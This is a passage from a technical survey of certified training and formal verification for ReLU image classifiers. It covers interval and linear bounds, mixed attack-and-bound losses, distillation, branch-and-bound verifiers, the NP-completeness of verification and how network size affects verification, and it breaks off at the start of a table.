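At 8/255, CROWN-IBP certified 33.06%, compared with 29.19% for the best of Zhang and colleagues' own IBP runs. Shi and colleagues later reached 34.97% with interval bounds alone, after improving the initialisation and normalisation. At this larger radius, the linear bound seems to have helped mainly by steadying the start of training, which other methods can do with less computation.

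More stable early training may still matter for small models. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on 35 small and medium-sized architectures. With a short schedule and without an ordinary loss term, IBP failed to converge reliably on all of them. CROWN-IBP did better at every schedule length.

### One bound for all classes

The backward pass carries one linear function for each rival class, so the computation grows with the number of classes. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) removes this dependence with a technique called loss fusion. The cross-entropy loss is the logarithm of a single number, $S = 1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-m_j}$. Loss fusion treats $S$ as the network's only output and computes a linear upper bound on it, which takes a single backward pass however many classes there are. The fused bound can also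 be tighter, because CROWN-IBP bounds each margin separately and so combines worst cases that may occur at different inputs, while loss fusion bounds the whole sum at each input. Xu and colleagues prove that the fused bound is never looser, given the same bounds on the margins.

They timed one pass through the CIFAR-10 training images for a seven-layer network on four graphics cards:

| Training | Time | Memory |
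|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.9 s | 4.4 GB |
| IBP | 22.2 s | 7.1 GB |
| Linear bound for each class | 56.1 s | 20.5 GB |
| Linear bound with loss fusion | 33.4 s | 10.3 GB |

On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, the version without fusion ran out of memory. Fusion helps less with the many embedded models that have only a few classes. A binary detector, for example, has only one margin to bound.

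### Why tighter bounds often train worse networks

If tight bounds are good for verification, they ought to be good for training too. The comparison by Jovanović and colleagues, in which IBP beat four tighter methods on MNIST, contradicts this, and their other experiments mostly show the same pattern. They trained and certified each network with the same bound:

| Bound | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity | MNIST, radius 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
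|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox (intervals only at unstable neurons) | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP with $\beta$ fixed at 1 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| CROWN | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |
| DeepZ (two parallel lines) | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |

A small example from Jovanović and colleagues illustrates a discontinuous loss. A network has one input $x$ between −1 and 1, one parameter $w$, and the output $\max(0, x + w) + 1$. For $w$ near zero, the smallest possible output is 1, and interval bounds give this value exactly. CROWN also gives 1 when $w$ is slightly negative, because it uses a flat line as the lower bound on the ReLU. When $w$ becomes slightly positive, CROWN switches to a line of slope 1, which falls to about −1 at the left end of the interval, so the bound on the output drops from 1 to about 0. The gradient just before the jump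 does not indicate that it is coming. In a real network, any unstable neuron can cause such a jump.

The same example shows that CROWN's bounds are not always tighter than interval bounds, since a line of slope 1 permits negative outputs that no ReLU can produce. The difference can be large on networks trained with IBP. On one such MNIST network, at a radius of 0.3, Zhang and colleagues certified 89.32% of the test images with interval bounds but only 34.74% with CROWN. A developer should therefore try both kinds of bound on a finished network, because a proof from either one is enough.

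Sensitivity is how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the weights. The numerator and denominator of the slope $u/(u-l)$ both depend on the weights, and each layer builds on the slopes of the layers before it. Jovanović and colleagues measure sensitivity by the degree of the formula for the output bound when the first layer's weights move along the gradient. For IBP the degree is 1, so the bound is made of straight pieces. For CROWN and DeepZ it can reach 1,536 with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, and 73,728 with three. These are upper limits rather than typical values, and they are much lower for small networks, but the MNIST network in the table had only three layers and IBP still did better.

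A controlled test supports the claim about jumps. Jovanović and colleagues loosened IBP by widening every interval before a ReLU by 1 on each side, and MNIST accuracy fell to 80.0%. They then widened the intervals by an amount between 0 and 1 that jumped as the weights changed, which always gives tighter bounds than the constant widening. With few jumps, certified accuracy was 81.8%, so the tighter bounds helped. With jumps a thousand times as frequent, it averaged 57.0% and varied widely between runs.

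In *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) explain the puzzle by the smoothness of the loss. They argue that tighter bounds give a better training objective, but that gradient descent can optimise it well only if the loss is smooth enough. Jovanović and colleagues object that the theory assumes a continuous loss, so it can't account for CROWN, CROWN-IBP or hBox. Both groups agree that the problem is in the optimisation, not in the bounds themselves.

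If so, a tight bound with a well-behaved loss should beat IBP, but such a bound has been hard to build. Jovanović and colleagues systematically generated variants of the existing relaxations and found that repairing one property tended to damage another. For example, fixing CROWN's lower slope at 1 for unstable neurons stops the slope from switching but creates new jumps where a neuron turns off. None of the variants beat IBP. Lee and colleagues developed a method with tight bounds and a loss surface about as favourable as IBP's, and it did best of the four methods they compared. More recently, Gaussian loss smoothing (2025) tries to make tight relaxations usable in training by smoothing the loss.

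### Mixing an attack with a bound

Adversarial training minimises a loss that may be too low (at most 0.47 in the running example), while the loss IBP minimises may be too high (1.70). Three recent methods seek a better balance between provability and natural accuracy by training on a loss between the two.

SABR, which Müller and colleagues published in 2023, propagates intervals through a smaller box. It runs a PGD attack, draws a box of radius $\tau = \lambda\epsilon$ around the resulting point, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and shifts the box inwards if part of it extends outside the ball. In the running example, if the attack finds (1, 0) and $\lambda$ is 0.2, the shifted box is centred at (0.8, 0). Both sums then lie between 0.4 and 1.2, so both neurons are always on. The bound on the margin is 0.1, and the loss is 0.64. This small-box training beat full IBP on Mao and colleagues'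 four-layer CIFAR-10 network.

TAPS splits the network into two parts. It propagates intervals through the first part, which gives a box of possible values at the split. A PGD attack then searches this box for the point that produces the worst output from the second part. The errors partly offset each other because the box is too large, which overestimates the worst case, while the attack may miss the worst point in the box, which underestimates it. A variant called STAPS starts from a small input box, as SABR does.

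TAPS makes a difference only if the network has some depth. In the running example, a cut before or after the ReLUs leaves a square that includes the impossible point where both neurons output 2. The attack finds that point, so the loss is again 1.70. TAPS also makes no difference in any other network with one hidden layer and two classes if the attack finds the worst point, because each hidden neuron affects the margin separately.

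MTL-IBP is the simplest of the three. It computes both losses and averages them:

$$L_{\text{MTL-IBP}} = \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}} + (1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{PGD}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the running example has a loss of 0.60. A similar method, CC-IBP, averages the margins before computing the loss, which gives 0.55. Both losses rise continuously from the attack loss to the interval loss as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. De Palma and colleagues call a loss with this property expressive and found the property crucial for good results, since the best balance varies with the dataset and radius.

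None of these losses is a sound bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value does not certify the image. In the running example, suppose the attack starts at (−0.5, 0), where both neurons are off. The gradient there is zero, so PGD stays there and returns a margin of 2.5 and a loss of 0.08. A SABR box of radius 0.2 around that point also gives 0.08, and MTL-IBP with $\alpha = 0.1$ gives 0.24. All three losses are below the true worst-case loss of 0.47.

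The final certificate is still sound, because a sound verifier checks the trained network over the whole ball around each test image, and its proof doesn't depend on the loss used in training. If training underestimated the worst case for some image, the verifier will fail to certify that image, and certified accuracy will be lower. These networks are also harder to verify. They generally need a verifier based on branch and bound, which can take minutes per image, whereas a network trained on full interval bounds can usually be verified with the same fast interval arithmetic.

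### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two papers from 2026 add knowledge distillation to these mixed losses, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network as well as to match the labels. The teacher is adversarially trained, so it has better natural accuracy and resists attacks better than a certifiable network, but it is almost impossible to certify.

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, makes the student imitate the teacher's features, meaning the values that enter the last layer. The method, CC-Dist, adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss. For each feature $i$, let $t_i$ be the teacher's value on the unperturbed image. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be a lower and an upper value for the student, each a mixture of its feature at the attack point and its interval bound, with the same $\alpha$ as in the main loss. The penalty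 is

$$\sum_i \max\big\{(a_i - t_i)^2,\ (b_i - t_i)^2\big\}$$

It is small only if the student's whole range for each feature stays close to the teacher's value, so it rewards imitation and narrow intervals together. De Palma used one seven-layer convolutional architecture for teachers and students and gave the verifier up to 600 seconds per image. The averages over six runs were:

| Test | Natural, CC-IBP | Natural, CC-Dist | Certified, CC-IBP | Certified, CC-Dist |
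|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 81.59% | 63.51% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 55.18% | 34.89% | 35.05% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 43.86% | 26.45% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.41% | 28.62% | 13.56% | 14.12% |

Natural accuracy improves more than certified accuracy, and at 8/255 the difference in certified accuracy is within the noise. Such a teacher helps even though, on the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, the verifier certified only 1.2% for the teacher, compared with 64.4% for its student. Teachers trained only on unperturbed images gave worse results.

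*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* introduces AD-CERT, which has the student imitate the teacher's class probabilities instead. It takes the MTL-IBP loss and replaces the attack part with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$L_{\text{AD-CERT}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

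The student is trained to match, on the attacked image $x_{\text{adv}}$, the teacher's output on the clean image. This amounts to adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. With an ordinary label, a larger margin always lowers the loss, but the teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives the correct class 90% and a rival 5%, the student's ideal margin over that rival is $\ln 18$, or about 2.9. The paper suggests that this finite target makes the loss smoother.

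Training the student on attacked images is essential. Without the interval part, a student that imitated its teacher only on clean CIFAR-10 images had 30.72% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255, compared with the teacher's 72.41%. A student that imitated the teacher on attacked images reached 73.62%.

AD-CERT, with the same kind of seven-layer network, has the highest certified accuracy so far among ReLU networks on five standard tests, but its lead is small. On CIFAR-10 it certifies 65.08% at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255, compared with published figures of 64.60% and 35.52% for CC-Dist. On MNIST it leads TAPS or STAPS by 0.01 and 0.03 percentage points, or one and three images out of 10,000. CC-Dist has higher natural accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 81.55% against 79.21% at 2/255.

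The paper's headline figure is a gain of up to 5.40 points over CC-Dist, but the gain over CC-Dist's published result is 0.48 points. The larger figure comes from a rerun of CC-Dist with AD-CERT's teacher and settings, in which CC-Dist certified only 59.80% at 2/255, nearly five points below its published result. Using the same setup for both is a fair way to isolate the method, but the settings were chosen for AD-CERT, and the paper acknowledges that more tuning might narrow the gap.

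Distillation is attractive for embedded models because a large teacher might help a small student learn some of what it cannot learn by itself. The main experiments in both papers do not test this, because the teacher and student have the same architecture. De Palma calls teachers with greater capacity a promising next step.

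## How does an exact verifier decide a case?

CROWN's lower bound of −0.5 leaves the running example undecided. An exact verifier decides it by treating "on" and "off" as separate cases for each unstable neuron. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the margin is a linear function of the input. Minimising the margin is then a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which standard software solves efficiently.

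### Finishing the running example

The example has inputs between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, and the margin $m = 2.5 - h_1 - h_2$. Splitting first on the sign of $x_1 + x_2$ gives this tree:

| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Smallest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole box | $0.5 - x_1$ | −0.5 | split on $x_1 + x_2$ |
| $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ | $1.5 - 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ | 0.5 | proved |
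| $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ | $1.5 - 1.5x_1 - 0.5x_2$ | −0.5 | split on $x_1 - x_2$ |
| $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$ | $2.5 - x_1 - x_2$ | 0.5 | proved |
| $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$ | $2.5 - 2x_1$ | 0.5 | proved |

If $x_1 + x_2$ is negative, $h_1$ is zero. Since $h_2$ is never more than 2, the margin is at least 0.5 and this case needs no further work. If $x_1 + x_2$ is positive, $h_1$ equals $x_1 + x_2$, but $h_2$ is still bounded above by the loose line. At the corner (1, 1), $h_2$ is 0 but the line gives 1, so the bound stays at −0.5. Splitting on $x_1 - x_2$ removes that line. The three final cases, or leaves, cover the whole box, and the margin is positive in each, so the network is robust.

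The same procedure finds counterexamples. If the constant in the margin were 1.8 instead of 2.5, the last case would have a minimum of −0.2. The network would reach that value at (1, 0), so that input would be an adversarial example.

A network with $k$ unstable neurons has up to $2^k$ on-off combinations. The example had two unstable neurons and four combinations, but it needed only three leaves because one branch ended early. With 20 unstable neurons there are up to 1,048,576 combinations, and a proof after two splits saves the verifier from checking up to 262,144 of them separately. The quality of the bounds therefore matters more than the speed of any single calculation.

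### A switch for every unstable neuron

Mixed-integer programming expresses the whole problem as linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues give each unstable neuron a switch $a$ that is either 0 or 1. If the sum $z$ entering the ReLU lies between $l$ and $u$, the output $h$ must satisfy

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1 - a), \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}$$

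When $a = 0$, the first and third constraints force $h$ to equal 0. When $a = 1$, the second and fourth force $h$ to equal $z$, so the constraints describe the ReLU exactly in both cases. Neurons that are always on or always off need no switch.

A solver then searches the ball for a point where another class scores higher than the correct one. It first lets each switch take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. For each neuron, this relaxation allows any point in the triangle between the ReLU and CROWN's upper line. In the running example, the smallest margin is again −0.5, at the point (1, 0) with both switches at 0.75. Since a switch must be either 0 or 1, the solver splits on one of the switches, and from there the tree is the same as before.

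Before building these constraints, Tjeng and colleagues spend most of their effort on $l$ and $u$. They compute interval bounds first and use slower linear programs only for neurons that still look unstable. They also compute the bounds over the ball around the image instead of over all possible images, and keep $l$ and $u$ separate instead of replacing them with $-M$ and $M$ for one large number $M$. They measured the effect of each choice on a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, at a radius of 0.1:

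| Version | Mean time per image | Mean number of search nodes |
|---|---|---|
| All three techniques | 3.5 s | 1.9 |
| Linear programs for every bound | 7.8 s | 1.9 |
| Bounds over all possible images | 58 s | 650 |
| One number $M$ for both bounds | 4,598 s | 1,279 |

An average of 121 ReLUs per image were possibly unstable, which allows about $2.7 \times 10^{36}$ on/off combinations. The solver needed fewer than two search nodes on average, and none for at least half of the images. The bounds also ruled out an average of 6.6 of the nine rival classes before the search began. Certified training had made this network's bounds unusually tight.

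### Repairing a candidate counterexample

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) starts from a tentative counterexample and tries to repair it. It is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold together. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex assigns a value to every variable, then repeatedly finds a variable outside its permitted range and adjusts the values until all the constraints hold or it shows that they cannot.

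Reluplex treats the input $z$ and the output $h$ of each ReLU as separate variables and lets them temporarily violate $h = \max(0, z)$. In the running example, a counterexample would need $h_1 + h_2$ to be at least 2.5. One possible run starts with every variable at zero and sets $h_1$ to 2 and $h_2$ to 0.5. The first ReLU's input is still 0, so the solver raises it to 2, which requires $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The second ReLU now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5. Raising its input to 0.5 while keeping the first ReLU's input at 2 would require $x_1 = 1.25$, which is outside the box.

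These repairs could continue forever, because no counterexample exists. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and, after five, splits that ReLU into an "on" case and an "off" case. If a counterexample does exist, the repairs may reach it without any split.

Each split also tightens the bounds on other neurons. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs fixed the state of all the others. When a case turns out to be impossible, the solver looks for the split that caused the contradiction. If the fifth of eight splits caused it, the solver can undo the last three at once.

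Their test case was ACAS Xu, an embedded collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original lookup table needed over 2 GB of memory, and its developers explored replacing it with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers.

Reluplex proved that 42 of these networks never output "clear of conflict" in a specified region where the intruder is directly ahead. The proofs took 7.8 hours and 52,080 splits in total. That is about 1,240 splits per network, although 300 ReLUs have up to $2^{300}$ combinations of active and inactive states. A harder property, concerning a distant and slow intruder, took about 110 hours for 41 networks and timed out on the other four. These proofs are more difficult than proofs about small balls around single inputs because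 they cover large regions of the input space.

Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. It measures the accumulated rounding error after every 5,000 pivots, the basic steps of simplex, and restores its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these measures do not guarantee soundness. A proof's validity can therefore depend on the verifier's arithmetic as well as the network's.

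Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, began as a from-scratch reimplementation with its own linear programming engine, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024). Researchers have since used it for many kinds of network analysis. Newer work also still builds on Reluplex, such as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for convolutional networks.

Early comparisons between Reluplex and general-purpose solvers gave opposite results. Reluplex solved eight simple ACAS Xu properties in at most 93 seconds each. On the same properties, Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, solved three in a second each and exceeded the four-hour limit whenever it had to split. Later, Tjeng and colleagues reported that their mixed-integer verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest adversarial change to MNIST digits. The networks and tasks differed, but given the table above, a likely explanation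 is that mixed-integer programming is slow unless the bounds are tight.

### Branch and bound

The methods so far have a common structure, which Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, set out as one algorithm. The verifier keeps a list of cases, starting with the whole ball, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a case from the list and split it into smaller ones.
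2. Compute a lower bound on the margin in each new case. If it is positive, discard the case, because it cannot contain a counterexample.
3. Try some actual inputs in the case. If one has a negative margin, stop and report it.
4. Put the undecided cases back on the list. If the list is empty, the network is robust.

Verifiers differ in which case they take next, how they split it and how they compute the bound. Reluplex fits this scheme, but its relaxation caps each unstable neuron's output at $u$ instead of using the sloping upper line. In the running example, this gives an initial bound of −1.5, no better than interval arithmetic. Bunel and colleagues combined the best parts of earlier methods, which sometimes made verification almost a hundred times faster.

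A verifier can also split the input region. In the running example, cutting the range of $x_1$ at 0 and then at 0.5 gives three boxes, with linear lower bounds on the margin of 0.1, 0.7 and 1.17. This proves robustness with the same number of leaves as before. Cutting the range of $x_2$ at 0 is less useful, because the bound is still −0.17 in both halves. Smaller boxes tighten the bounds at every layer, but a cut may leave ReLUs unstable, so no fixed number of cuts guarantees an exact calculation.

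Input splitting works well for small networks with few inputs, such as those in ACAS Xu, and may also suit an embedded model that reads a few sensors. It works poorly for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, because one split usually changes little. For networks with this many inputs, Bunel and colleagues split on ReLUs instead. They quickly estimate how much splitting each ReLU would raise the lower bound, then split the one with the largest estimated gain.

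### Moving the search to graphics cards

Solving a linear program for every case is slow, and linear program solvers are hard to run in parallel on a graphics card. CROWN runs well on graphics cards, but it computes its worst case over the whole box and does not use the constraints that splits add.

In the running example, $h_1 + h_2 = 2x_1$ when both neurons are on. The conditions $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$ together imply $x_1 \ge 0$, so the minimum of $2x_1$ is 0, whereas over the whole box it is −2. If a second layer used this sum, a verifier that relied on the −2 bound might treat one of that layer's neurons as unstable when it was not, and split on it unnecessarily.

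Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, include the constraints by adding a multiplier for each split. Here the bound becomes

$$2x_1 \;\ge\; \min_{x \in \text{box}} \big[\, 2x_1 - \beta_1 (x_1 + x_2) - \beta_2 (x_1 - x_2) \,\big], \qquad \beta_1, \beta_2 \ge 0$$

The expressions in parentheses are not negative in this case, so subtracting them cannot raise the value, and every choice of multipliers gives a sound bound. The bound is −2 when both multipliers are 0, −1 when both are 0.5, and 0, which is exact, when both are 1. The verifier improves the multipliers with a few steps of gradient ascent and can process many cases at once.

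The verifier built on this method is alpha-beta-CROWN. The "alpha" is the slope of the lower line under each unstable ReLU, which the verifier also adjusts by gradient ascent instead of fixing at 0 or 1. Alpha doesn't affect the running example, because both hidden neurons lower the margin and only their upper lines matter. Wang and colleagues report that the method runs up to a thousand times as fast as branch and bound with linear programs, and alpha-beta-CROWN won the 2021 international competition for neural network verifiers. If a user stops the verifier early, the worst remaining case still gives a sound lower bound.

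### Avoiding splits

A tighter relaxation can make some splits unnecessary. A cutting plane is an additional linear constraint that every real output of the network satisfies but some points in the relaxation do not. In the running example, CROWN's upper lines allow $h_1 + h_2$ to reach 3. But $x_1$ is at most 1, so $h_1 \le 1 + x_2$ and $h_2 \le 1 - x_2$. Adding these two constraints gives $h_1 + h_2 \le 2$, so the margin is at least 0.5 without any split.

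Tjeng and colleagues had already noted that such constraints could tighten the mixed-integer encoding. The encoding is exact for a neuron on its own, but it does not use the separate ranges of the inputs that make up $z$. A neuron with many inputs has an enormous number of possible cuts, so a practical verifier can add only a few useful ones. Newer branch-and-bound verifiers add cuts to bound propagation and can derive some of them from cases they have already proved.

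Domain clipping uses a failed bound to shrink the search region. The first bound in the running example was $m \ge 0.5 - x_1$, so any counterexample must have $x_1 \ge 0.5$. The verifier can discard the rest of the box and recompute the bounds. In the remaining part, both sums lie between −0.5 and 2, the upper lines are tighter, and the margin is at least 0.1, which proves robustness without any splits. Clipping takes little compute because it reuses a linear function the verifier has already computed.

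Even when splits are necessary, the verifier does not have to compute a bound after each one. Bounds usually rise along a path down the tree, so there is normally one depth at which a case changes from undecided to proved. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) search for that depth by splitting on several ReLUs at once and backtracking if they go too far. This reduced the average time by 17% to 30% on 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems.

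The bound does not always rise, because alpha-beta-CROWN adjusts its slopes again for each case and may find worse ones. The bound rose without interruption along at least 97% of paths on four of the five networks, but along only 72% on the fifth. A temporary fall can make the search less efficient, but it does not affect soundness, because the verifier still discards a case only if its bound is positive.

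### Changes to a few pixels

The cases above all allow small changes to every input value. An attacker might instead change a few pixels by any amount, and a certificate at a radius of 2/255 does not cover even one pixel that turns from black to white. The permitted images no longer form a single box, because the attacker can choose which pixels to change, and a 28 × 28 image has about $2.4 \times 10^{12}$ sets of five pixels.

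*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) adapts branch and bound to this problem. For a linear bound, the verifier calculates how much damage each pixel could do and adds the largest contributions, one for each pixel the attacker is allowed to change. This sum is often too pessimistic in a deep network, so FocusBranch splits the problem into cases by where the changed pixels are.

One kind of split creates a case for each possible pixel and assumes in that case that the pixel has changed. Another uses overlapping groups. For example, suppose at least two changed pixels are among pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8. There are six possible pairs, and each one falls within at least one of three groups, {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}. If the verifier proves the three groups safe, it does not have to check the pairs separately. If a case is still undecided when all the locations are fixed, FocusBranch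 passes it to a mixed-integer solver.

Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks with between 384 and 34,688 neurons, mostly on MNIST. They left out images that the network misclassified or for which they already had an adversarial example. The previous best verifier was a 2026-era combination of covering groups and linear bounds called CoVerD+top-t-GP:

| Pixels changed | Images tested | Proved by FocusBranch | Proved by previous best |
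|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 950 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 131 |

The tests ran on a server with four high-end graphics cards, with a time limit of half an hour per image for all but the largest network. Part of the improvement comes from running cases in batches, which the older verifier cannot do. On convolutional networks, FocusBranch usually chose the older way of splitting, so batching probably explains much of its lead there. The steep fall between four and six pixels also shows how quickly the growing number of combinations offsets the benefit of better bounds.

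### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues stated that neural network verification is NP-complete. More precisely, the NP-complete question is whether a network has an input, such as an adversarial example, that meets one set of linear conditions and produces an output that meets another. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP.

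The earlier argument for membership in NP was to guess an input and run the network on it. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that inputs are real numbers and that the argument set no limit on how many digits the guess might need. They instead guess an activation pattern, with one bit per ReLU for whether it is on or off. Fixing the pattern makes the network linear, so a single linear program can determine whether a suitable input exists. This proves membership in NP because linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. It also supplies the missing limit on digits, since a linear program that has a solution has one whose number of digits is polynomial in the size of the program.

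To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, they repaired a translation from 3SAT. This problem asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can represent a clause:

$$1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$$

Each clause gives 0 if all three of its values are 0, and 1 otherwise. The network adds up these results, and the output condition requires the sum to equal the number of clauses. The difficult part is preventing inputs such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false, but an extra pair of ReLUs for each input can do this.

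Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output, and also when the weights and constants are limited to zero, one negative value and one positive value. Verification is therefore not easy in general, even when a network is shallow or its weights are coarse. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) extends NP-completeness to networks with fixed-precision arithmetic.

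A fixed limit on the number of ReLUs also limits the number of activation patterns, so the total time is polynomial in the size of the rest of the network. The same reasoning applies to unstable neurons once the verifier has bounds that fix all the others. With ten unstable neurons, the verifier has to solve at most 1,024 linear programs, but with thirty it may have to solve over a billion.

NP-completeness describes how the difficulty of verification grows across all possible networks. A particular network can still be easy to verify, as the MNIST network with 121 unstable ReLUs was. An adversarial example is short and anyone can check it by running the network, but a proof of robustness may need a tree with exponentially many leaves.

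If P differs from NP, which is still an open question, no method can decide every case in polynomial time. Even a proof that they differ would not show that verification takes exponential time, because some growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential. Claims that it must take exponential time need a stronger assumption, usually the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which 3SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables.

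That hypothesis is false. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported OpenAI's refutation on their blog *Computational Complexity* in October, so lower bounds for verification that relied on the hypothesis are no longer supported. NP-completeness doesn't depend on the hypothesis and still holds.

The refutation has had no visible effect on practical verifiers. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of the new 3SAT algorithm as roughly $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$ for $n$ variables. If we ignore constant factors, the exponent for 1,000 variables falls from 1,000 to about 380, which still means far more steps than any computer could run. Translating a network's arithmetic into true-or-false variables would also make $n$ much larger. FocusBranch, which appeared a month after the refutation, still relies on linear bounds and Gurobi.

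## How small must a network be for exact verification?

An exact verifier's running time depends mainly on how many neurons are unstable in the ball around an image. Developers of embedded models rarely know that number, and the number of kilobytes the weights occupy, which they do know, is a poor guide. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool settled every case for a network with 138 million parameters, but did not settle 28 of 180 cases for a group of networks with about a million parameters or fewer.

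### Parameters, neurons and inputs

In a fully connected layer, every neuron has its own weights, so the weights far outnumber the neurons. A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the image and has a separate neuron for each position. Sharing weights reduces the number of parameters (Lê, Wolinski and Arbel, 2023, *Efficient Neural Networks for Tiny Machine Learning*), but every position still has its own ReLU.

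The two counts can differ enormously within one network. CNN7 is the seven-layer network that most research on certified training uses. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, list its layers, which give these totals for CIFAR-10:

| Layer | Weights | ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 64 filters | 1,728 | 65,536 |
| Convolution, 64 filters | 36,864 | 65,536 |
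| Convolution, 128 filters, half resolution | 73,728 | 32,768 |
| Two more convolutions, 128 filters each | 294,912 | 65,536 |
| Fully connected, 512 neurons | 16,777,216 | 512 |
| Output, 10 classes | 5,120 | 0 |
| Total | 17,189,568 | 229,888 |

The convolutions contain about 2% of the weights but nearly all the ReLUs, so shrinking the fully connected layer would save most of the memory while removing almost no ReLUs.

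Only unstable ReLUs can force a split. In the first layer, a neuron with weights $w$ and constant $b$ is unstable when the attacker can push its sum past zero:

$$|w \cdot x + b| < \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Suppose each first-layer neuron of CNN7 has 27 weights with an average size of 0.1. The attacker can change the neuron's sum by at most 0.021 at a radius of 2/255 and by 0.085 at 8/255. If the sums for the unperturbed image are spread evenly between −1 and 1, about 1,400 of the 65,536 neurons are unstable at the smaller radius and about 5,600 at the larger. The number of unstable neurons in a network therefore depends on the image, the radius and the weights.

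Bounds loosen with depth, and loose bounds can also make a stable neuron look unstable, so a deep network is usually harder to verify than a shallow one with the same number of ReLUs. According to Li and colleagues, linear relaxations alone cannot certify any useful robustness for networks with more than about ten layers.

The number of inputs matters most when it is very small, because the verifier can then split the input region instead of the ReLUs. One group of networks in the 2026 competition had two inputs and up to 67 million parameters. The winning tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, settled all 32 cases, each of which let both inputs range from −2 to 2.

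### The same architecture, easy or hopeless

It is possible to make a network harder to verify without changing any of its outputs. Suppose a neuron's sum $z$ always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is always on and outputs $z$. This expression gives the same output:

$$2 + \max(0,\ z - 2) - \max(0,\ 2 - z)$$

It has two ReLUs, both unstable. Relusplitter destabilises neurons throughout a network without changing the function the network computes. The competition included 120 cases on ordinary networks and their altered versions. The two best verifiers settled all 120. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that combines an attack with linear bounds and never splits, settled only 52.

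Training has a much larger effect. Mao and colleagues trained a CNN7 adversarially on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, and the verifier certified none of the first ten images. When they trained the same architecture with MTL-IBP at the same radius, the network withstood attacks on 67.69% of images and the verifier certified 64.41%, leaving about 3% undecided. With plain IBP, 0.11% were undecided. On MNIST, an easier task, the adversarially trained network withstood attacks on 98.97% of the digits at a radius of 0.1, but the verifier again certified none of the first ten.

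The number of ReLUs was the same each time. Certified training tightens the bounds, so the verifier can prove more neurons stable. Mao and colleagues also found that fewer neurons are active in certified networks, and the verifier doesn't need to split a neuron that stays off throughout the ball.

Ladner and colleagues report how often alpha-beta-CROWN ran out of time on networks trained with MTL-IBP. It had 1,000 seconds for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images:

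| Network | ReLUs | Radius | Timeouts |
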